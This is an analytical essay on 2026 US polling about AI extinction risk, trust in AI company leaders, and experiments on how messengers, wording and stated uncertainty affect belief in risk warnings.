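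Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38 per cent of respondents were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Asked how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 45 per cent said not at all, 29 per cent said "not so much" and only 3 per cent said a lot. The sample was 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

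Quinnipiac's 73 per cent measures worry and Politico's 63 per cent measures belief about the size of the risk, so the ten-point difference doesn't show that alarm grew during September. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent may reasonably be very concerned about it, and would still tell Politico that the risk is very small.

Wording also affects people's answers about policy. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent said that AI was already good enough and that companies should pause development, while 31 per cent wanted them to carry on. Quinnipiac offered four choices, including a slowdown. Only 30 per cent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent chose to slow down. Some of Politico's 48 per cent probably wanted a slowdown and chose a pause as the closest option.

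By then the parties disagreed more about policy than about danger. The clearest evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because its researchers put both kinds of question to the same 1,320 people in June and July. Democrats and Republicans were 5 points apart on whether AI would be bad for the country and 22 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate it. The autumn polls look similar, including an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026):

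| Answer | When | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | June–July | 41% | 36% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | September | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 80% | 58% |
| Companies should pause AI development | September | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) |
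| AI is developing too fast | October | about three-quarters | about half |

After Donald Trump attacked the warnings, three in five of his own voters believed in the danger, so the belief was not confined to Democrats. His attacks may have affected what those voters wanted done, but the partisan gap over regulation had been slightly wider, at 24 points, in February and March, before that summer's warnings.

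All the respondents in these polls were Americans. Most of the companies operate in the United States, and its president took a side in the argument, so people in Britain, India or China may see the same executives quite differently.

### Believing a warning from someone you distrust

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in AI leaders, and 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, a view close to what those leaders were saying. The two groups largely overlapped, since at least 47 per cent of respondents must have belonged to both.

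A person who thinks AI executives are greedy or careless has good reason to fear what they build. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people who trusted the authorities less tended to see more risk in hazards they knew little about, and most people know little about advanced AI. Distrust of a developer makes its safety claims harder to believe, but it can make claims about risk easier to believe, including the developer's own.

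Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) separates belief in a warning from trust in the speaker. For this poll, 1,087 adults answered questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April, and the firm transcribed and sorted their answers. In one question, the firm quoted Elon Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?"

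Many respondents took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the technology he warned about. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited than most to manage it. Slingshot gives no percentage for people who believed the warning, and Musk is an unusual test case because opinions about him are so strong. Still, the answers show that people can believe a warning about AI without trusting the person who gives it to manage the risk.

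Quinnipiac's question didn't specify what respondents were trusting AI leaders to do. Respondents who took it to mean running AI safely could distrust the leaders and still believe their warnings, but this would be harder for those who took it to mean telling the truth. The Politico poll suggests that respondents had safety in mind, because about half of Americans thought the warnings were sincere, while only about a quarter told Quinnipiac that they trusted the leaders.

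### Why people might accept the warnings

People may see the warnings as claims against interest. A majority of those who chose between sincerity and marketing in the Politico poll chose sincerity, so most people evidently do not take it as advertising when an executive says his product could kill them. People also suspect the companies' motives. In May, a CBS News/YouGov poll asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Big majorities saw gaining power and replacing workers as reasons, while smaller majorities credited the companies with wanting medical and scientific advances (CBS News, 2026).

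Slingshot found some sign that people think better of a company when its decisions hurt its business. Its interviewers told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had then blacklisted the company. Respondents from both parties praised Anthropic, and some counted the blacklisting in its favour. However, they were praising the company's conduct, and the interviewers didn't ask whether they now found its warnings about extinction more believable.

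The poll also cannot show whether people judged an executive's sincerity before or after forming a view on AI risk. People who already think AI is dangerous will naturally find an executive who agrees with them sincere, and people who think the danger is nonsense will look for another motive.

Prior dislike of AI explains more of the pattern. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 54 per cent had an unfavourable opinion of AI and 43 per cent a favourable one. In the Annenberg survey that summer, 39 per cent expected AI to be bad for the United States over the next ten years and 18 per cent expected it to be good. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. People who already dislike AI will tend to distrust those selling it and to believe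 bad news about it from any source. Poortinga and Pidgeon found this pattern for genetically modified food.

But dislike of AI cannot fully explain why people fear it. In the Fox News poll 53 per cent of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, and in September 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity. The two groups are not identical, and opinions may have soured over the summer, but some people almost certainly both liked and feared AI. Most people's feelings about AI also depend on how it is used. In the Annenberg survey in February and March, 57 per cent expected AI to be good for medical research, while in June and July only 6 per cent expected it to be good for privacy.

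People may also have been believing someone other than the executives. Jacob Coxon had just resigned, and politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had called for federal action. Hinton's earlier warnings might also help account for Politico's result, though his briefing to Congress cannot, because he gave it the day after the poll closed. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its October poll, brought up the film *The Terminator*. Respondents may have reached the same conclusion as AI leaders years earlier without listening to any of them, though Futurism concludes from the Politico poll that the public broadly believes what AI leaders are saying.

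In August, Engagious (2026), a consultancy testing messages about AI, found that telling respondents to worry about catastrophic risks because of others' warnings did not make the case plausible. This counts against the idea that a list of worried people is enough to persuade the public. Respondents supported all six policies in the test, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Many people who told the September pollsters that they wanted a slowdown may also have held that view without accepting the gravest warnings.

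The opinions that pollsters measured repeatedly hardly moved, which is evidence against another obvious explanation for public fear of AI, incidents in the news such as the July attack on Hugging Face. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, much the same as in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a change within the margin of error. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing it on their own (33 per cent). The second figure would probably be higher if the July attack were the main source of their fear.

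These measures are about AI in general, so they could miss a change in what people think about extinction. But much of the fear of extinction was there before the attack. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Dislike of AI and long familiarity with the idea of extinction probably explain more of September's answers than the executives' credibility does. Believing that the executives were sincere may have helped, but showing this would require comparing people who think the warnings are sincere with people who think they are marketing but otherwise feel the same about AI, and nobody has published that comparison.

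### Answers that cost nothing

Survey respondents can say in a few seconds that AI might destroy humanity, and the answer commits them to nothing. In Jain's poll, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. About 2 per cent thought extinction likely and did list AI, or roughly one in 13 of those who thought it likely. Among all other voters, about one in 18 listed AI. Rounding makes both ratios imprecise, but voters who thought extinction likely seem to have been hardly more inclined than others to treat AI as a priority.

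Some of them may have answered gloomily because the question was gloomy. Others may have meant it but seen no point in voting on the issue, particularly as few Americans in the October AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He was more worried about driverless trucks taking his job.

People can also answer sincerely without having a firm or informed opinion. Half of the respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer when asked whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society. Most of Slingshot's respondents did not know enough about the AI companies to tell them apart, so many people who are asked whether they trust Amodei or Sam Altman are rating the industry instead. Slingshot's respondents mostly opposed the use of AI in war when the question was general, but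 the largest group supported it when Slingshot described how the US military had used AI to pick targets in Iran.

The Annenberg researchers have better evidence that some of these attitudes are real, because they interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, whereas random answers would have produced a correlation near zero. The same interviews show that opinion can change quickly on a local question. In four months, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while expectations for the country stayed about the same.

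None of these surveys recorded whether worried people had acted on their concern. Even opposition to a data centre was only an opinion given to a pollster. Asking people what they intend to do would be only a little better, since they can also state an intention without acting on it.

The best way for a survey to detect what the September warnings changed would have been to interview the same people repeatedly, as Annenberg does, and ask them about extinction in August and again in October. Researchers would still have struggled to tell which warning changed people's answers, because several warnings and Trump's attacks on them came within about two weeks, and the people who followed the news most closely were probably already the most interested in AI. To isolate one messenger's effect, researchers have to choose at random who hears him.

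## Experiments that change the messenger or the message about AI

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) applied Hovland and Weiss's method of changing the source and keeping the text to claims about AI's effect on the environment. Its final sample was 2,142 Americans recruited online and randomly assigned to five groups. Two groups read the good news that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, two read the bad news that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland does, and the fifth read nothing. For each piece of news, one group saw it credited to scientists and the other to a news article. The two versions differed only by a few words and a link.

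The news itself had a large effect. On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (AI will help it), the group that read nothing averaged 8.5. Good news raised the average by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and by 20.7 when it came from a news article. Bad news lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from scientists and by 30.4 when it came from a news article. The messenger made a significant difference to only one outcome in the study, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Hafner, Elmes and Read on how people choose their heating, in which changing the wording had an effect but changing the messenger did not.

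Messengers can still matter. Hovland and Weiss found a wide gap between Oppenheimer and Pravda, but nearly all their students trusted Oppenheimer and hardly any trusted Pravda. A news article that reports a scientist's findings is credible partly because the scientist is, and neither messenger obviously gains if people believe the claim. By Bayes' rule, a listener who thinks two sources are equally likely to raise a false alarm should believe them equally, which is roughly what Brodeur and colleagues found. The same listener might react very differently to Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton.

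The news changed beliefs much more than policy views. Bad news lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental effect by 29 points on average, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points. It made people say they would use chatbots less, but didn't make them less willing to use an AI-enabled thermostat.

Opinions also changed on matters that the texts never mentioned. People who read about electricity use became about 10 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, and people who read about efficient buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot. Readers seem to judge AI as a whole. So if people's general opinion of AI fell after a warning about cyberattacks, that would not show that they had accepted the warning.

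### Who warns of catastrophe

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares company heads, academics, officials, religious leaders and former employees giving the same warning of catastrophe. The closest studies changed something else along with the speaker, or removed the speaker.

Engagious tested scripts in focus groups in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, and conservatives did not. Musk's name evidently wasn't enough to win conservatives over, but the script named all three men together, so the test can't show whether any one of them made it more or less convincing.

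In August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified. Most had not heard of the attack before, which may help explain why it had so little effect on the polls.

A real event may well persuade people better than a list of worried executives, since the audience doesn't have to trust the executives' judgement. It still has to trust the script's account of the event. But the August script had other changes too: an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and the claim that AI is dehumanising in place of the claim that it makes people dumber. Engagious also did not assign people to the scripts at random and published no scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

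Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, had the right material for a messenger experiment but used it for something else. They showed almost 6,200 Americans statements about AI by five public figures and removed the names to keep reactions unbiased:

| Who had said it | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
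| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress will bring enormous gains | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The Pope's words were the most popular, but they were about moral discernment, which is hard to object to, and the result doesn't show whether people would believe a pope who warned of extinction. Toscano and Stone could have measured the effect of each name to within about four percentage points if they had shown the names to only a random half of the sample.

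A survey by the Institute for Family Studies randomly assigned each respondent a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one of three positions on AI, and asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. This shows that voters of both parties like the policy, but a voter could support a politician for it without believing anything he said about catastrophe. The institute itself campaigns against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

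*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. One was by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The others were a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning by Bill Joy that was mostly about other technologies, and a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the readings as a whole. But Russell and Aschenbrenner made different arguments in different styles, so if one persuaded more experts, his reputation might not be the reason.

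### What happens when the message changes

More researchers have varied the message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that people who warn of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already doing. In three experiments with 10,800 people, participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The samples came from the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*.

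Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and disinformation. Present harms worried people much more throughout. This is good evidence that worrying more about one risk does not make people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about politics, because survey respondents can be very concerned about every risk, while legislatures have time for only a few bills and newspapers have limited space on the front page.

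The best tone for a warning about AI may depend on whether the speaker wants to raise alarm or win support for a law. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful appeal about existential risk from AI raised people's perception of the risk most, while a hopeful appeal increased support for regulation most. The hopeful appeal also made people think regulation would be more effective, which probably explains part of its advantage, since frightened people who think nothing can be done have little reason to support a law. However, the fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

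In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which subjects would move people to act. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of 15 questions showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently than those about jobs.

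Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to do this. That doesn't make their data wrong, and their result is probably unwelcome to many who share their aim. They attribute the result to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth, and finding it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

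But their method only ranks the messages against each other. The lowest-ranked message may still persuade people, as headlines about catastrophe did in Hoes and Gilardi's study. It is also possible that even the top message changes nobody's behaviour. The same project's focus groups raise this doubt about messages on jobs, since participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of political action because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

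Three messages per theme is also very few. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average score rose to zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A better line about extinction might also have raised the score for existential risk, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than the wording.

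The survey also took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. Engagious' August groups support the idea that people respond to concrete harm, but they also suggest that catastrophic risk can become concrete. If so, catastrophic risk may not stay in last place, where it ranked in 2025.

The label "AI" can itself make people more wary. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested how 1,491 people from a representative American panel responded to short texts about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. One group read about advances that used AI, and the other read about advances that didn't. People trusted the AI advances less, and the gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. The texts also described different discoveries, such as a cervical cancer detector and a chatbot companion, so the label may not explain the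 whole difference. Still, a messenger who reassures people about AI may have to overcome some distrust of the subject before people consider who is speaking.

### Human-like language and safety testing

Critics often complain that talk of AI systems "thinking" or "deciding" misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of the same articles. Some participants read either that nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Others read articles about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films, in one of the same two styles. After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants, 718 of whom had read one of these four sets of articles.

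The language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined both technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including views on whether testing AI systems can prevent harm, and were inconclusive on the other. People who want to warn the public may be worrying too much about which verbs they use in a single text, though years of hearing that chatbots think could still have an effect.

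A fifth group of 97 people read a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that safety testing works. Their answers about testing were about 37 times as likely if their confidence had changed as if it had not. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI.

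If the change in confidence is real, claims about AI risk may make claims about AI safety harder to believe, even when different people make them. An outside evaluator could publish a careful assessment of a model, but people who have heard months of warnings might doubt that anyone can assess one.

However, this result could reflect a change in the questions rather than the effect of the reading. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked one set of questions about safety testing before the reading and a different set afterwards, in the same order for everyone. If people tend to be more sceptical on the second set, their confidence would appear to fall whatever they had read. Comparing the doomsday group with the other four groups, which answered the same two sets, would remove this problem, but the published test compares the doomsday group only with its own earlier answers. The finding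 about society is more reliable because that question stayed the same. Both findings could also partly reflect people guessing what the researchers wanted.

### Ten surveys of 50 people

An earlier study compared real articles and videos to find out which warnings work best. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity. Each survey had 50 participants from the United States and the Netherlands and used one article or video. Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. They then read the article or watched the video and answered again.

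On average, people's estimates of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. There was no group that answered twice without seeing a warning, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from the warning and how much from being asked about AI and extinction twice. (The surveys in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) have the same weakness.)

The share of people who moved AI up their list of threats, or added it, ranged from 26 per cent for the weakest item to 64 per cent for the strongest. This measure did not count anyone who moved AI down, so inconsistent answers would also have made the items look effective. But some items probably did work better than others, because inconsistency should affect all ten about equally and the range is too wide to be mostly luck. If every item had moved 40 per cent of people on average, samples of 50 would typically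 have produced a range of about 21 points, not 38.

The surveys cannot show why some items did better than others. A CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking did well, and one reader of the results attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another doubted that explanation and praised how smoothly the writer James Barrat spoke on CNN. Both explanations fit the data, but the clip may also have done well because it was a video, since videos raised people's estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. The speaker, the medium and the argument all changed from one item to the next, so their effects could not have been separated even if each survey had included 50,000 people.

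### How many people it takes

Small groups would be a problem even if only the speaker changed. Suppose about half the audience believes a warning, and researchers want to know whether one messenger convinces three percentage points more people than another. Among American adults, that difference is about eight million people.

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

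Here p is the share who believe the warning (0.5) and d is the gap in that share between the two messengers (0.03). The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no gap, and 0.84 gives the experiment 80 per cent power, so it would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. The calculation is 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,400 people per group.

Because the formula squares the gap, a gap half as large takes four times as many people:

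| People in each group | Smallest gap the experiment can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 394 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 4,400 | 3 points |
| 39,200 | 1 point |

Groups of 50 can therefore detect a difference as large as the one between Oppenheimer and Pravda, but not much smaller ones. Brodeur and colleagues set a minimum group size of 394, aiming to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). That is about 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question where about half of people say yes. By pooling good and bad news they could detect somewhat smaller differences, but they would probably have missed a messenger effect of three or four points.

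Researchers need fewer participants if they ask for everyone's opinion before the experiment, because they can then subtract much of the variation that already existed. With a baseline question as stable as Annenberg's on AI's impact on the country (a correlation of 0.64), the required sample would fall from 4,400 to roughly 2,600.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use two short texts, each worded the same for every reader. One would be a risk claim, for example that AI agents may soon be able to carry out cyberattacks that nobody can stop. The other would be a safety claim, that tests have shown a new model's risks to be under control. Each participant would read one randomly chosen text, attributed to a randomly chosen speaker. The texts would leave out how many experts agree and how sure the speaker is, because either might affect belief on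 its own.

The choice of speakers depends on what the researchers want to learn:

| Comparison | What a gap would show |
|---|---|
| Company head and university scientist | Whether suspicion of the company outweighs its inside knowledge |
| Current and former employee of the same company | What resigning adds to a warning |
| Company head and government official | Whether people prefer an outsider's word |
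| Religious leader and university scientist | Whether moral standing can make up for a lack of expertise |
| Any speaker and no named speaker | Whether the speaker matters at all |

The experiment needs both texts to show whether people discount everything a company head says or only what serves his interests. If they discount everything, he should do worse than the scientist on both texts. If they think he gains by reassuring people but loses by alarming them, he should do much worse than the scientist on the safety text and perhaps better on the risk text. With 4,400 people in each of the four groups (17,600 in all), the experiment could detect the second pattern if the gap between the two speakers differed by about four points between the texts. Adding every speaker in the table would require several times as many people, and the researchers would have to name the important comparisons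 in advance because there would be so many.

Researchers would also have to choose between naming famous people and using job titles. The public actually hears from famous people, but it would be wrong to attribute invented statements to them. For the risk claim, researchers could use the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which Hinton, Altman and Amodei all signed. No similar statement exists for safety claims, so that half of the experiment would probably need unnamed speakers such as "the head of a leading AI company". Participants would have weaker feelings about unnamed speakers, so the experiment might understate how much the messenger matters.

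After reading, participants would say whether they believed the claim, how worried they were and which policies they supported. To measure action, the researchers could offer a link for writing to a member of Congress and count how many used it. They should also ask what participants thought the speaker stood to gain.

The researchers would question everyone again about four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss found that credible sources had lost nearly all their advantage by then. If the same happens with AI, the extra influence an organisation gains by paying to find the perfect spokesman would last only about a month. If three in ten participants drop out, each group would have to start with about 6,300 people for 4,400 to remain. Participants in all the groups would be exposed to news about AI during those weeks, so the news would not by itself favour one speaker.

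These experiments would not be very expensive. Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant 75 cents. At that rate, paying 17,600 people for the first round would cost about $13,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees. A nationally representative sample would cost more.

The experiment would still measure only persuasion. To learn whether the public's trust is warranted, researchers could add old forecasts about AI, some that came true and some that did not, and credit each to the person who actually made it. They could then see whether people believed the better forecasters more.

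## Experiments on certainty, uncertainty and expert disagreement

A warning about AI may be more convincing if the speaker sounds sure of it, or if other experts agree. Research uses "certainty" for three things: how sure the speaker sounds, how uncertain the evidence is, and how sure the listener feels. Evan Hubinger could have given his estimate of the risk, more than 10 per cent, firmly or hesitantly. The evidence might fit a risk of 1 per cent about as well as a risk of 50 per cent. A listener might have felt certain that AI companies should slow down, while having no idea which figure was right. In a medical example from *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness*, a patient who hears that a drug has a 10 to 70 per cent chance of easing her chronic pain may be quite certain that she wants it.

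### How sure the speaker sounds

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, who had each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning stocks he gave a 70 per cent chance rose about 70 per cent of the time. The extreme adviser was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. Price and Stone explain this with a "confidence heuristic", by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is more often right about whether a stock will rise.

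An invented example shows what the students were overlooking. Both advisers expect the same ten stocks to rise, and seven do. The moderate adviser gave each stock a 70 per cent chance and the extreme adviser gave each 95 per cent. One standard measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between each forecast and what happened (1 for a rise, 0 for no rise), so a lower score is better:

- Moderate: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21
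- Extreme: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 = 0.27

Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, which beats the extreme adviser.

If people use this heuristic on AI, it should help experts at both extremes, because they sound surer than a colleague who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

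Confidence can also make witnesses less credible when they make a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. They found an error-free witness more credible if the witness was absolutely sure, but when the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, they found the unsure version more credible. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness at first, but found the unsure one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

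The first experiment had only about 12 students per version, so it would be weak evidence without the second. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached a similar conclusion from two further experiments with opposing witnesses. They argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they have no other information, but rely on it less once they can see how well a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy.

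People can rarely check forecasts of catastrophe, so a speaker who is overconfident about extinction may keep the advantage of confidence. He is more likely to lose it if he also makes forecasts about the near future, which are easier to check. By September 2027 everyone will know whether a swarm of AI agents has seized the internet, as Dario Amodei warned might happen, although saying "might" partly protects him. The mistake in the car accident experiment had nothing to do with the accident, so a confident AI forecaster who gets a small prediction wrong could lose credibility on extinction too.

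### How uncertain the evidence is

Scientists often fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people, which suggest that the loss depends on how they admit it. In the first experiment, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only that number, a second also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

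Pooled across the four experiments, these were the effects compared with giving the number alone, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Adding a range | Adding a statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.55 means that about 71 per cent of those who saw the number alone trusted it more than the average person who read the statement did. Giving a range had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

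The statement may have done more damage because it told people that the number could be wrong without telling them how wrong. But in the second experiment, halving or doubling the range, or changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Most people probably don't know what a wide range for unemployment looks like, and they may know even less about ranges for AI risk.

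Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding a range to the headline figure did not detectably reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. But these readers already trusted the statisticians, whereas few Americans trust the heads of AI companies.

Unemployment figures describe the present or the recent past, while AI warnings are mostly about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) compared current figures with forecasts in an experiment in Britain in May 2020. Some of the 2,309 participants read how many people had been dying of Covid-19 each day, and others read a forecast for the coming week of about 591 deaths a day, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding a range did not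 reduce trust in either the current figure or the forecast. Stating the uncertainty in words reduced trust in the number but not in its source. In a larger experiment on current figures, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Admitting uncertainty did not increase average trust in the figures in either experiment.

Average results can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25 to 49 per cent of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Giving a range might therefore lead some listeners to trust someone who warns about AI more, and others to trust them less.

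On this evidence, a scientist who thinks the risk is between 5 and 20 per cent would do better to say so than to say that nobody really knows. But the ranges in these experiments came from official statistics and epidemiological models. A range for the risk of human extinction comes mostly from judgement, so people might reasonably trust it less.

A range can also describe disagreement between experts, and people seem to react to this differently. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experiments and separated "technical uncertainty", such as error ranges and probabilities, from "consensus uncertainty", or disagreement among scientists. Technical uncertainty had either positive effects or none. Consensus uncertainty never had positive effects, and it accounted for most of the cases in which uncertainty reduced belief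 or credibility.

Van der Bles and colleagues found a small fall in trust, which suggests that technical uncertainty is not always harmless. Counting positive and negative results also doesn't show how large the effects were, and their sizes are hard to compare because researchers measure uncertainty in so many ways. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 different measures in 58 studies. Still, the distinction between technical uncertainty and disagreement is bad news for people who warn about AI, because much of the uncertainty about AI risk is open disagreement among experts.

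### How sure the listener feels

Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that trust mattered less to people who felt well informed about a hazard, but people can feel well informed without being so. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding of GM food and then gave them a science quiz, with questions such as whether all plants and animals have DNA. More than 2,000 American and European adults took part, according to CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019). The most extreme opponents thought they knew the most and scored the lowest.

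The quiz covered general science, and only five of its questions were about genetics. Someone who opposes GM food because she dislikes corporate control of seeds can know a great deal about that issue without doing well on a biology test. Confident wrong answers also scored lower than hesitant wrong answers, which could penalise overconfident people twice, so Fernbach and colleagues repeated the analysis with each answer marked simply right or wrong. The study can't show whether false confidence makes people more extreme or extreme views make them feel better informed.

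Fernbach and colleagues found a similar pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change, so it may not hold for AI. Scientists broadly agree that GM food is safe to eat, which gave reason to suspect strong opponents of overconfidence. Scientists have no such agreement about AI catastrophe. If the pattern does hold for AI, people who are sure there is no danger may be as overconfident as people who are sure of catastrophe.

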